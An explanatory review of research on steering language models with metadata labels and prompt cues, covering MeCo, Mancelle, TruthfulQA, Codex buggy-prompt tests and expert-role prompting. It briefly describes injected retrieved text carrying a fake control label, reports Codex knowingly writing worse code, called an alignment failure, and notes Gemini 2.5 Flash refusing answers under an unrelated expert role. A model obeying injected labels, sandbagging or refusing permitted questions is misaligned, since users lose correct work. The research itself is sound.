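The idea goes back at least to CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues presented in 2019. They put "control codes" at the top of its training documents, so a user could pick a code to set the kind of text the model wrote. According to Castillo and colleagues, the codes came from structure the text already had, such as its web address or the section of Reddit where it appeared.

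In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used labels for quality instead of source. They automatically scored how well each passage of the training text fitted human preferences, then tagged it "good" or "bad". The model learned to continue both kinds of text, and users could begin with the "good" tag to get the better kind. According to Castillo and colleagues, this reduced undesirable output with little loss on other tasks. The tags don't correspond to any one source, since a forum and a newspaper both contain good and bad passages.

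### How MeCo works

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". During the first 90% of training, each document has a line above it, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", that names the site but not the page. The model can use this line to predict the document's text, but the training procedure computes the penalty only on that text. In early trials, including the line in the penalty slightly lowered later test scores.

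In the last 10% of training, called the cooldown, the documents have no labels. Without this stage, the model would never have seen text without an address before being given such a prompt. Gao and colleagues tested several schedules on models with 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 160 billion tokens. Each model's score is its average over ten sets of questions on subjects such as school science and everyday knowledge. Each prompt contained five worked examples followed by the question, with no label.

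| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No labels (standard model) | 55.7 |
| Labels throughout | 50.3 |
| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Labelled first, then a 10% cooldown (MeCo) | 56.7 |

The model trained with labels throughout did especially badly on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, scoring 37.2% compared with the standard model's 64.8%. A 20% cooldown worked about as well as a 10% cooldown, but a 30% cooldown lowered the average score to 56.2.

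A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match the score that MeCo reached with 160 billion. Labels also raised the average score in all six comparisons that Gao and colleagues ran, across four model sizes and three corpora, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Results on individual tests were less consistent. In the main comparison, MeCo gained 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lost 1.6 on Social IQA, which asks about social situations.

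The labels did not make MeCo better at next-token prediction in general. On unlabelled text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model.

Gao and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. To estimate how much the results varied by chance, they took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the ten-test average and 0.9 points for CommonsenseQA alone. This check doesn't capture variation from the first 90% of training, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

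### Steering with real and invented addresses

Users can also steer the model with these labels. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for Social IQA, and put it at the top of the prompt. They did not try alternatives, so they could not have tuned the addresses to the questions.

These addresses raised the standard model's average from 55.7 to 55.8 and MeCo's from 56.7 to 57.2. MeCo's half-point gain is small for tests of about 1,000 questions each, and chance could account for much of it. The two models' gains were also more similar than the averages suggest. On CommonsenseQA, the address added 1.3 points for the standard model and 1.4 for MeCo. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, it added 1.9 points for the standard model and 1.6 for MeCo. Ordinary web pages contain many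 addresses, so a standard model can learn something about them too.

Gao and colleagues found larger effects when they removed the worked examples and used the addresses of two real sites, the trivia site Fact Monster and 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The table gives MeCo's scores, including on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

| Address in the prompt | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
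|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

The 6.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA is too large to attribute to the choice of 1,000 questions. Gao and colleagues credit a gain of this size to the invented factquizmaster.com in their introduction, but to the real factmonster.com in their detailed results. They did not report the same test for the standard model, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on training with labels.

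It is also unclear whether the trivia address made the model more careful about facts. A quiz site's address suggests that a question and a short correct answer will follow, which helps when the prompt contains no examples. Five worked examples supply the same information, and when the prompt included them, a quiz address added only 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA.

The 4chan address lowered the scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, which seems small if the model was answering as 4chan's users would. A label can steer a model only toward the part of a source that the corpus kept, which may explain this. The corpus's makers had used an automatic filter to keep only pages that looked high in quality, so any remaining 4chan pages were probably not typical of the site.

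Gao and colleagues also tested whether a label could make the output less toxic. They generated 4,096 short texts from each model with no prompt and another 4,096 with only Wikipedia's address as the prompt, then scored the texts with an automatic toxicity classifier. The address lowered average toxicity for both models, and more for MeCo. This matches the real source, since Wikipedia articles rarely contain insults. But the prompts didn't set a subject, so the test doesn't show how either model would continue an abusive prompt.

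### Why an invented address can work

No training document came from factquizmaster.com, so the model can't have learned what that site is like. Gao and colleagues do not explain why the address still has an effect. The most likely explanation is that the model processes an address as a series of word-pieces. Many real quiz sites have "quiz" or "fact" in their names, and a model that has learned what text usually follows those pieces can apply that to an address it has never seen.

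Training gives the model a reason to learn this. The most common 2% of addresses cover 65% of the documents in the corpus, which leaves the other 98% of addresses with few documents each. For a site with only a handful of pages, the words in its name may be the best available clue to its content. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most common addresses and replaced the rest with "unknown", the average fell by 0.3 or 0.4 points, which suggests that the rare addresses helped too. (With one run for each model, differences of this size are weak evidence.)

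Another experiment used a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", in place of each address. Pages from the same site still shared a label, but the label contained no information about the site. The resulting model scored 56.7, the same as MeCo. This suggests that labels can help a model learn more efficiently from the corpus just by grouping related documents. Labels with only the last part of the address, such as "org", produced a lower average of 56.2, presumably because those groups are too broad.

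A model trained with random strings as labels probably couldn't be steered with invented ones, because a new random string has no parts the model would recognize. Gao and colleagues tested the model without labels in the prompt, so their experiment doesn't test steering directly.

The model can learn what a random label means only from the pages below it in training, so using that label in a prompt should steer the model toward the source's real text. An invented address works only through associations with the words in it, so it should steer the model more toward what people expect such a site to contain. A real, readable address like en.wikipedia.org can work in both ways, and the results so far don't show how much each contributes.

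### When labels hurt

Training with labels can also make a model worse at recognising a source when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial grammars, where they knew which "source" had produced each string of symbols.

Each string begins as a single symbol. At each of five levels, a set of rules replaces every symbol with two or three others. Each level has two sets of rules, and the program picks one at random, so there are 32 possible grammars. A full label lists all five choices, and a partial label lists the first one or the first three. In training, half the strings had a label and the other half had blanks in its place.

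Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the first few symbols of a string, with no label, and measured how often it completed the string grammatically.

| Label used in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| First choice | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| First three choices | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
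| All five choices | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

When the prompt contained only five symbols, models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely, while a model trained without labels did well. With longer prompts, the labelled models caught up, and those trained with partial labels did slightly better than the unlabelled one.

The researchers also tried to identify the grammar from each model's internal state using simple classifiers. After five symbols, the classifiers were little more accurate than chance for the models trained with three or five choices in the label. After 50 or 100 symbols, most of the difference from the unlabelled model had disappeared.

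Their explanation uses the same two factors as the sum over sources. An unlabelled document trains the model both to infer the source and to predict how that source continues. A labelled document states the source, so it trains only the prediction. Training with labels therefore makes the model better at continuing text from a known source but worse at recognising a source from little evidence. A long enough prompt makes the source easy to recognise, so the improvement in the continuations becomes visible.

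All the models had nearly the same average next-token loss on unlabelled strings, even at the positions where those trained with labels couldn't identify the grammar. A developer who monitored only that loss would have missed the problem.

It isn't clear how far this result carries over to real text. Five symbols from an artificial grammar reveal very little about which grammar produced them, while the vocabulary and punctuation of even a short English question give some evidence of its source. The experiment also used small networks and only 32 grammars. Still, many people give chat products short, unlabelled prompts, and the models trained with labels did worst on prompts of that kind.

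### Which labels help on web text

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label on real web pages: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a pair of categories for topic and format. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Throughout training, 90% of the text had a label and 10% had an empty one.

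Only the address helped the models learn faster. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 over nine tests, compared with 46.7 for the standard model, and it had matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens. With no examples, the two models scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7. The gain with longer prompts fits what Higuchi and colleagues found, but the addresses did no harm with shorter prompts, so the collapse in the artificial grammars did not recur.

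Fan and colleagues also trained a model on the MeCo schedule but could not reproduce its advantage. It scored 46.7 with five examples, the same as the standard model, and 46.2 with none, half a point lower. They used a different corpus, model and testing software from Gao and colleagues, any of which might explain the disagreement. So the claim that addresses speed up training has independent support, but MeCo's schedule does not.

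*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same basic set-up, revised the conclusion about other labels. It reports that quality scores and topics do help if they are detailed enough. Quality scores rounded to a single digit left the average at 46.6, while scores with two digits raised it to 47.3. Replacing the fixed topic and format categories with open-ended descriptions written by a language model raised the average from 46.7 to 47.3. The address remained slightly ahead at 47.7. The researchers averaged three training runs for each kind of label that beat the standard model, which makes these gains more credible than those from a single run.

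They also split the address into parts. The site name alone gave an average of 47.2, and the rest of the address, which often describes the page, gave 46.9. The opening "https://" gave 46.6, no better than the standard model, even though most of the network's attention (the weight it gives to earlier tokens when computing the next one) fell on it. Attention is therefore a poor guide to how much a piece of text contributes.

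Identifying a source may not be the only way labels help. In one control, the researchers put the same five new, meaningless tokens above the documents, and the average still rose to 47.1. The model's attention to these tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality documents, which suggests that it had used them to store its own estimate of quality. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a place to store that estimate, whatever the label contains.

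The models trained with addresses kept more information about who wrote a text. The researchers trained classifiers to identify which of 13 journalists wrote a *Guardian* article, using only the model's internal state after at most 100 tokens. The classifiers did best on models trained with addresses or detailed topics, and worst on the standard model. Labels that name only a website apparently also helped the network represent individual writing styles.

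### Amplifying a label

Adding a suitable label to the prompt again raises test scores modestly. In the earlier comparison, Fan and colleagues put a hand-picked label before each test question. The average score rose from 47.8 to 48.3 for the model trained with addresses, from 46.7 to 47.5 for the one trained with topics, and from 46.6 to 47.0 for the one trained with quality scores. On CommonsenseQA, Fact Monster's address added 0.9 points, far less than the 6.2 points that Gao and colleagues reported without worked examples.

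Fan and colleagues then exaggerated the label's effect. At each step, they computed the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the label and once without, and combined the two:

guided probability ∝ P(token | text, no label) × [ P(token | text, label) ÷ P(token | text, no label) ]^γ

The program ignores the label when γ is 0 and uses it normally when γ is 1. Higher values give extra weight to tokens that the label makes more likely. For example, if the label raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.04, setting γ to 1.5 gives it a weight of about 0.057, before the program rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

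GPT-4o scored the continuations from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and correctness. On health prompts, the model trained with topics scored 8.01 with no label, 8.26 with the label "Health" and "Knowledge Article", and 9.07 when that label was amplified with γ at 1.5. The same label and amplification barely changed the standard model's score. On history prompts, amplifying the address of *Britannica* raised the standard model's score by 1.57 points and the labelled model's by only 1.03. The labelled model gained more in four of the six combinations of subject and label, so training with labels usually made the models easier to steer in this way.

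The sample outputs show that a steered text need not resemble its source. Fan and colleagues had the model trained with addresses continue "Paris is known for". With the address of a medical news site, it wrote that insulin and X-rays were discovered in Paris, though they were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. With the address of *The New York Times*, it described Paris as big, beautiful, rich and old. With the address of Reddit, it praised the food and nightlife, then described a community of actors called "REDdit".

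None of these examples reads much like the site in question. Reddit users rarely explain what Reddit is, so the last one looks more like a text about Reddit than one from it. The follow-up study suggests a possible reason, which is that a model trained with full web addresses learns to copy words from the label because they often recur in the page below it. Amplifying the label may also have strengthened this copying.

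Stronger amplification can make the output absurd. The model trained with topics was given the labels "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog" and prompted to explain why Julius Caesar was assassinated. At γ = 1, the output attributed the assassination to his killers' fear that he would threaten their power, then moved on to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, it gave his taste in makeup as the reason, and at γ = 4, his jewellery. The labels changed the subject and tone as intended, but stronger amplification made the explanation false.

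### Keeping the label out of the text

All these labels are part of the text the model reads, which is a weakness when some of that text comes from someone other than the person who wrote the label. Suppose a company sets up a model to write like an encyclopaedia, and a web search adds a forum thread to the prompt. If the prompt has no label, the thread can shift the answer toward forum writing, as the chatty sentence did in the two-source example. Even if it has one, the thread can contain a line that looks like a different label, and the model has no reliable way to tell which line the company wrote.

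Castillo and colleagues built a model called Mancelle to deal with this problem. Its encoder network reads only control signals, and its decoder network reads the text and predicts the next token. The decoder can use the encoder's output, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so text in the prompt can't change a control signal.

The signals describe the content of the coming passage and don't name its source. Castillo and colleagues made them by running educational web pages through an existing model, Gemma 3, and using a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many separate features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable kind of content. The researchers discarded rare, very common and unclear features and grouped the rest into 844 units, each with a written description. Every training passage came with a list of some units that were present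 in it and some that were absent.

The signals come from the passage the decoder is about to predict, so they contain information that the earlier text lacks, and using them lowers the penalty. To make the decoder rely more on the signals, Castillo and colleagues spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next. The model also learned to predict the signals for the next passage, so it can write without any from the user. To steer it, a user mixes the desired signals, which can come from example texts or a one-sentence description, into the predicted ones.

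The main version has 3 billion parameters. Castillo and colleagues asked it to bring 100 concepts into its answers, and a language model rated how strongly each concept appeared and how good the answer was. For comparison, they steered three ordinary models of similar size using several methods, including prompts, extra training for each concept and changes to the network's internal state.

Mancelle showed the concepts more strongly than Pythia, the model with the most similar amount of training, did with any of these methods. It did about as well as two more capable models, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, did with a simple prompt. Its overall quality was lower than theirs, but it was trained on less than 5% as much text. A version of Pythia trained further to follow such prompts beat Mancelle when nothing in the text opposed the steering. When other text in the prompt worked against the steering, Mancelle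 kept most of the effect, while the prompted Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 lost most of it.

These models differ in many ways besides the separate channel. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained two models on the same data: a smaller version of Mancelle with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million. This Mancelle was much easier to steer than the ordinary model and held up better against opposing text, which is better evidence that the separate channel makes the difference.

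Mancelle is still a small experimental model. Its corpus contained only 54 billion different tokens, repeated nearly ten times during training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 35.0%, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5. Castillo and colleagues estimate that producing the signals for a corpus large enough to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing as the training itself.

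The separation is also incomplete. When the model predicts its own signals, it bases them on the text, so the prompt can still influence them indirectly. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals. They tested only concepts, so it is still unknown whether a separate channel could make a model follow the facts and habits of a particular source, such as Wikipedia.

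## Prompts that bring out common misconceptions and faulty code

A prompt can steer a model toward a poor source even when the user names no source. In the earlier two-source example, one chatty sentence undid most of the benefit of a formal opening. Real prompts often contain similar cues, such as a question that assumes a superstition is true or a program with a bug. Two experiments from 2021 measured the effect of these cues, one using popular misconceptions and the other using computer code.

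### Questions with a popular wrong answer

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) pointed out in *TruthfulQA* that a model can give a false answer either because it learned too little or because it learned its corpus well. For example, GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. Better training should fix that kind of error. But if most of the corpus repeats a myth, better training makes the model more likely to repeat it too. The paper calls this second kind of false answer an *imitative falsehood*.

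For TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions. They used what they learned from this test to write 380 more, which they did not test in advance.

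An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was a true answer. The researchers judged separately whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access gave answers that were true 94% of the time and both true and informative 87% of the time.

The default prompt contained six ordinary trivia questions with sensible answers. The "helpful" prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who was told to research carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt contained three answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist, including one that recommended crystals and astrology for feeling better. Two other prompts imitated a chat between strangers and a blog post.

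| Prompt given to the largest GPT-3 | True | True and informative | False but informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (Professor Smith) | 58.1% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% | 62.9% |
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% | 70.6% |
| Default (trivia) | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
| Harmful (conspiracy theorist) | 12.5% | 10.9% | 86.8% |

The professor prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers over the default, but it barely increased the share that were both true and informative. Most of the gain came from answers that gave no information, presumably because the prompt included instructions on when to decline. The prompt was still useful because it roughly halved the number of false answers that could mislead someone. However, this result does not show that GPT-3 drew on better-informed text when it wrote as a professor.

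The harmful prompt did reduce the number of useful correct answers. With the professor prompt, GPT-3 wrote that aspartame, a sweetener, is not known to cause any health problems. With the harmful prompt, it listed cancer, diabetes, autism and brain tumours among the effects. None of the three examples in the prompt mentioned sweeteners, so the model had carried over the attitude of the example answers to a new subject.

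The default prompt scored lower than no prompt, partly because of how Lin and colleagues selected the questions. They kept 437 of them because GPT-3 tended to fail them with that prompt. On a truth score from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.066 over all the questions but only 0.031 on the 380 they had not tested this way.

### Why larger models did worse

With the default prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 gave fewer true answers.

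| Parameters in GPT-3 | True | True and informative | False but informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

Part of this trend comes from the scoring, which counts an empty answer as truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The larger models replaced empty answers with popular myths, but they didn't give fewer answers that were both true and useful. The larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't score points with an empty answer.

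The selection of questions could also have produced the trend, because it removed questions that the largest model got right. Lin and colleagues had three reasons to think that this wasn't the main cause. A separate family of models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, showed a similar decline, although the questions hadn't been chosen based on its answers. Rewording the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words to remove the myth, for example by asking about chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies, larger models did better. On the 380 questions that were not selected this way, though, the largest GPT-3 scored slightly higher than the next largest, so the decline may not have continued to the largest size.

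Lin and colleagues added results for three later models: InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences; DeepMind's Gopher; and an Anthropic model trained to behave as if its prompt always asked for honest answers. At large sizes, all three improved as they grew, reversing the earlier trend. Without its extra training, Anthropic's model still got worse as it grew.

### Bugs in the prompt

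The second experiment, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), used Codex, a model that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on public code. The researchers took 158 short programming problems, each with tests to check a solution. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character. These solutions looked normal and usually ran, but gave wrong results.

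In one test of Codex, each prompt contained three solved problems before the new one, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. It also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. Adding the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little.

Codex did better on the same problems after clean examples, which shows that it could have written better code. OpenAI's researchers therefore called this a failure of *alignment*, meaning that the model could do what the user wanted but did something else. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. They suggested, among other remedies, labeling training code by quality and putting the "high quality" label in the prompt, much like the preference tags that Korbak and colleagues later tested.

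They also considered whether the buggy code had confused the model because it was unlike anything in training. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, since the training code came from GitHub, which contains plenty of code with the same mistakes.

### Errors as evidence about the writer

Both results follow from the sum over sources if the sources include careful and careless writers. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 40%. A buggy function is then eight times more likely to come from a careless programmer than from a careful one, and three buggy functions by the same programmer multiply the odds that the programmer is careless by 512.

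| Functions in the prompt | Probability that the writer is careless | Probability of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 20% | 12% |
| None | 50% | 22.5% |
| Three buggy | 99.8% | 40% |

The order matches what Codex did. The calculation also suggests why the gap grew with size. A network that can't tell a buggy function from a correct one gets no evidence from the examples, so it should predict a bug 22.5% of the time in every row. A network that recognises bugs can separate the rows, and better prediction then means writing more bugs after a buggy prompt. (There is a duller explanation for part of the gap, which is that a small model fails so many problems anyway that bad examples have less to spoil.)

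The people who most need help tend to write the prompts most likely to bring out misconceptions and faulty code. For example, a beginner pastes in code that already has bugs, and someone worried about a health myth asks about it in the words of people who believe it.

### Do models group truthful writers together?

Truthful writers are harder to picture as one group than careful programmers are. A medical agency and a newspaper, for example, are reliable on different subjects, and their text carries no label marking it as accurate. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models nevertheless learn to group such sources into a truthful *persona*, because their texts share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. Under this hypothesis, a model infers from the prompt whether a truthful or untruthful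 persona is writing, and answers accordingly.

The researchers first tested whether they could predict, before a model answered a question, if its answer would be true. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, and trained simple classifiers to make this prediction from its internal state. The best classifier scored about 65% on F1, a measure of accuracy on which a perfect classifier would get 100%. That is better than chance but far from reliable. The score rose as the model read more of the question. The classifier also beat chance within five of the six largest question categories, so subject matter alone did not explain the result.

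Next, they trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. This raised the share of true answers from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, and even 20 correct examples in the prompt, with no extra training, raised truthfulness substantially. The model could hardly have learned the test answers from so few unrelated examples, so the training had probably changed which of its existing answers it gave.

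But the training may have taught the model something shallower than truthfulness, such as a habit of answering "no". Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On a different collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error of about ten points. Training on false answers still had a clear effect, lowering the score to 31%.

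Another result is harder to explain. Training on correct answers to ordinary trivia lowered the share of true answers on TruthfulQA by 15 points, to 24%, although correct answers should be evidence of a truthful writer. The researchers had expected no change, because trivia questions rarely have a popular false answer. If conspiracy theorists and professors would answer a question equally well, a correct answer is no evidence about which of them is writing. This explains why trivia wouldn't help, but not why the score fell. It may also be why the six trivia answers in Lin and colleagues' default prompt didn't help GPT-3.

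To control what the model learned from, Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 for some writers and 1 for others. Each equation began with its writer's name. In one corpus, some writers nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The network then predicted that a writer who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on a fourth, which that writer had never used in the training data. In a second corpus, each of the main writers was truthful about a different pair of operators. This corpus still contained true equations for every operator, but the network no longer made that prediction reliably.

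Classifiers could also recover both the true and the false answer from the network's internal state, whichever writer the equation named, so the network apparently computed both answers and selected one. If large models work the same way, the correct answer is still present in the model's internal state when a prompt brings out a myth. However, the equations gave the arithmetic networks the writer's name, and a large model usually has to guess who is writing from the text.

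### Copying without a writer

A model might also repeat errors without inferring anything about who made them. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models prompts with up to 40 examples of a sorting task, such as deding whether a sentence is positive or negative. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J was right 65.5% of the time after correct labels and 37.4% after wrong ones. When it was wrong, it increasingly chose the wrong label used in the examples, so it was following their pattern rather than making random errors.

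A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional answer after each one. In GPT-J, the answers after good and bad examples were about equally accurate until the 13th or 14th layer, where their accuracy diverged. Much of the loss in accuracy after bad examples came from a few attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. These heads picked up the labels of similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between good and bad prompts by 38.9% on average, with almost no loss after good examples.

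Copying therefore explains a good part of this effect, but more than half of the gap remained. The task also gives the model an unusually good reason to copy, because a consistent swap of labels could be a new convention that the user wants it to follow. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified more groups of heads involved in handling false examples. These heads help a model learn rules from examples, whether the rules are right or wrong. According to the study, removing them may therefore damage useful abilities, such as solving ciphers and doing arithmetic in base 8.

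Copying and inference lead to different predictions. If a model only copies, its mistakes should match the type of those in the prompt and disappear when there is nothing relevant to repeat. If it infers a careless writer, mistakes in one subject should lower accuracy in another. A credible note that a tester planted the errors should also remove this effect, because the errors would no longer be evidence about the writer. The comment in the Codex prompts was close to this test. It helped little, which slightly favours copying, but it was an instruction to write correct code and did not include an explanation of where the bugs came from.

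Chess experiments give some evidence that models infer a player's skill from the prompt rather than just copying mistakes. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied networks that predict the moves of chess games and keep an internal estimate of the players' skill. The researchers started games with 20 random moves, which make the players look weak, and then raised that estimate directly. The larger network won up to 2.6 times as many games against a weak chess program, so it could already play better from those positions. It also couldn't simply copy a bad move into a new position. But random openings are unusual, so unfamiliarity may have contributed to the poor play.

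Spelling mistakes don't fit either account neatly. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typing errors to questions that each model had answered correctly, and larger models kept more of their accuracy. If large models treated every flaw as a sign of a careless writer, the errors should have hurt them most, as bugs did with Codex. But typing errors also make a question harder to read, and larger models are better at working out what it meant, which could hide any effect on the kind of writer the model infers.

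### What remains in newer models

Ordinary instruction training does not remove the effect of bad examples. When given false examples, all three instruction-trained models that Halawi and colleagues tested did better if the researchers stopped their processing early, as the base models did.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes have this effect. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models could do this perfectly on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

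To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They checked only whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, so earlier errors did not count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the conversation also reduced accuracy. Larger models were no more resistant to the planted errors and may have been more affected.

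A model that predicts the output of an unreliable calculator would behave this way. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that models trained mostly to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors. Simple copying doesn't explain this behavior well, because each turn requires a new sum and the earlier wrong totals don't indicate the next one.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected by the planted errors. This may be because developers usually train such models with rewards for correct answers, whatever the earlier text looks like. Working through each step afresh may also help, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

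This experiment provides little evidence about errors that come from the user. A model can recompute a sum from the numbers it is given, but it can't check a false belief about aspartame that way. Post-training clearly made models more truthful on TruthfulQA, but their default answers may have improved while a credulous prompt still makes them less truthful. To test this, researchers would need to ask current assistants the same questions after neutral and after credulous text, with and without written reasoning. The TruthfulQA questions are no longer ideal for this because they have been public since 2021, and newer models may have trained on the answers.

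For code, the newer evidence is indirect. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to complete code at places where programmers had made mistakes in real projects. The models produced the buggy version about as often as the correct one, and were right much less often than on ordinary code. This is what we would expect if the models imitated a corpus full of common bugs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a bug in the prompt. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that putting correct, relevant examples in the prompt can substantially reduce bugs, which agrees with the Codex result for correct examples.

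## Telling a chat assistant that it is an expert

Many users open a prompt with a sentence such as "You are a world-class physicist", hoping for a more accurate answer. User guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all recommend giving the model a role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice. Expert roles rarely improved chat assistants' accuracy, and roles that implied ignorance often reduced it.

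### Why an assistant responds differently from a base model

In a base model's prompt, "The following answer is by a professor of physics" is evidence about who wrote the next passage. A chat assistant treats "You are a professor of physics" as a user's request, which it can satisfy by changing its vocabulary. The request is not evidence that a physicist is writing the reply.

Post-training has also left less room for improvement. It rewarded good answers, so the Assistant, the default persona, already tries to answer correctly. The earlier two-source example, in which the careful source was right 90% of the time and the careless one 40%, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose post-training raises the careful source's starting share from 0.20 to 0.95, and a cue in the prompt is 20 times more likely to come from one source than from the other.

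| Careful source's starting share | No cue | Cue for the careful source | Cue for the careless source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (base model) | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| 0.95 (assistant) | 88% | 90% | 64% |

In this invented example, the same cue that raised the base model's score by 32 points raises the assistant's by about two, but a cue for the careless source now lowers it by 23. A post-trained model may not behave like a mixture of sources. If it does, giving it an expert role should improve its answers only a little, while giving it an ignorant role should make them worse.

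### The Wharton experiment

Basil and colleagues tested four OpenAI models and two Google models on questions from two multiple-choice exams. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field score 65% on it, while skilled non-experts score 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web. The researchers took 300 questions from the second exam, MMLU-Pro. These cover engineering, law and chemistry and have ten options each.

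Each model answered every question 25 times under each of 12 prompts. One prompt assigned no role, and eight described a world-class expert in a particular field. The other three described a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA, no expert role reliably improved any model. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the four-year-old role also lowered GPT-4o's. The young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points, the only significant gain, but this may be due to chance. Testing 11 roles on six models gave 66 comparisons, and even if no role had any effect, the probability of at least one result that extreme would be more than a quarter.

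On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved. Five expert roles helped it, and the engineer role raised its score by 8.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so Basil and colleagues suspect the improvement is a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Matching the expert to the question did not help either. The physicist role did not raise scores above the baseline on the GPQA questions, even in physics. But when the role came from an unrelated field, such as economics for a physics question, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually explaining that it lacked the expertise. A real economist might do the same, so the role did change the substance of the replies, though few users would want this change.

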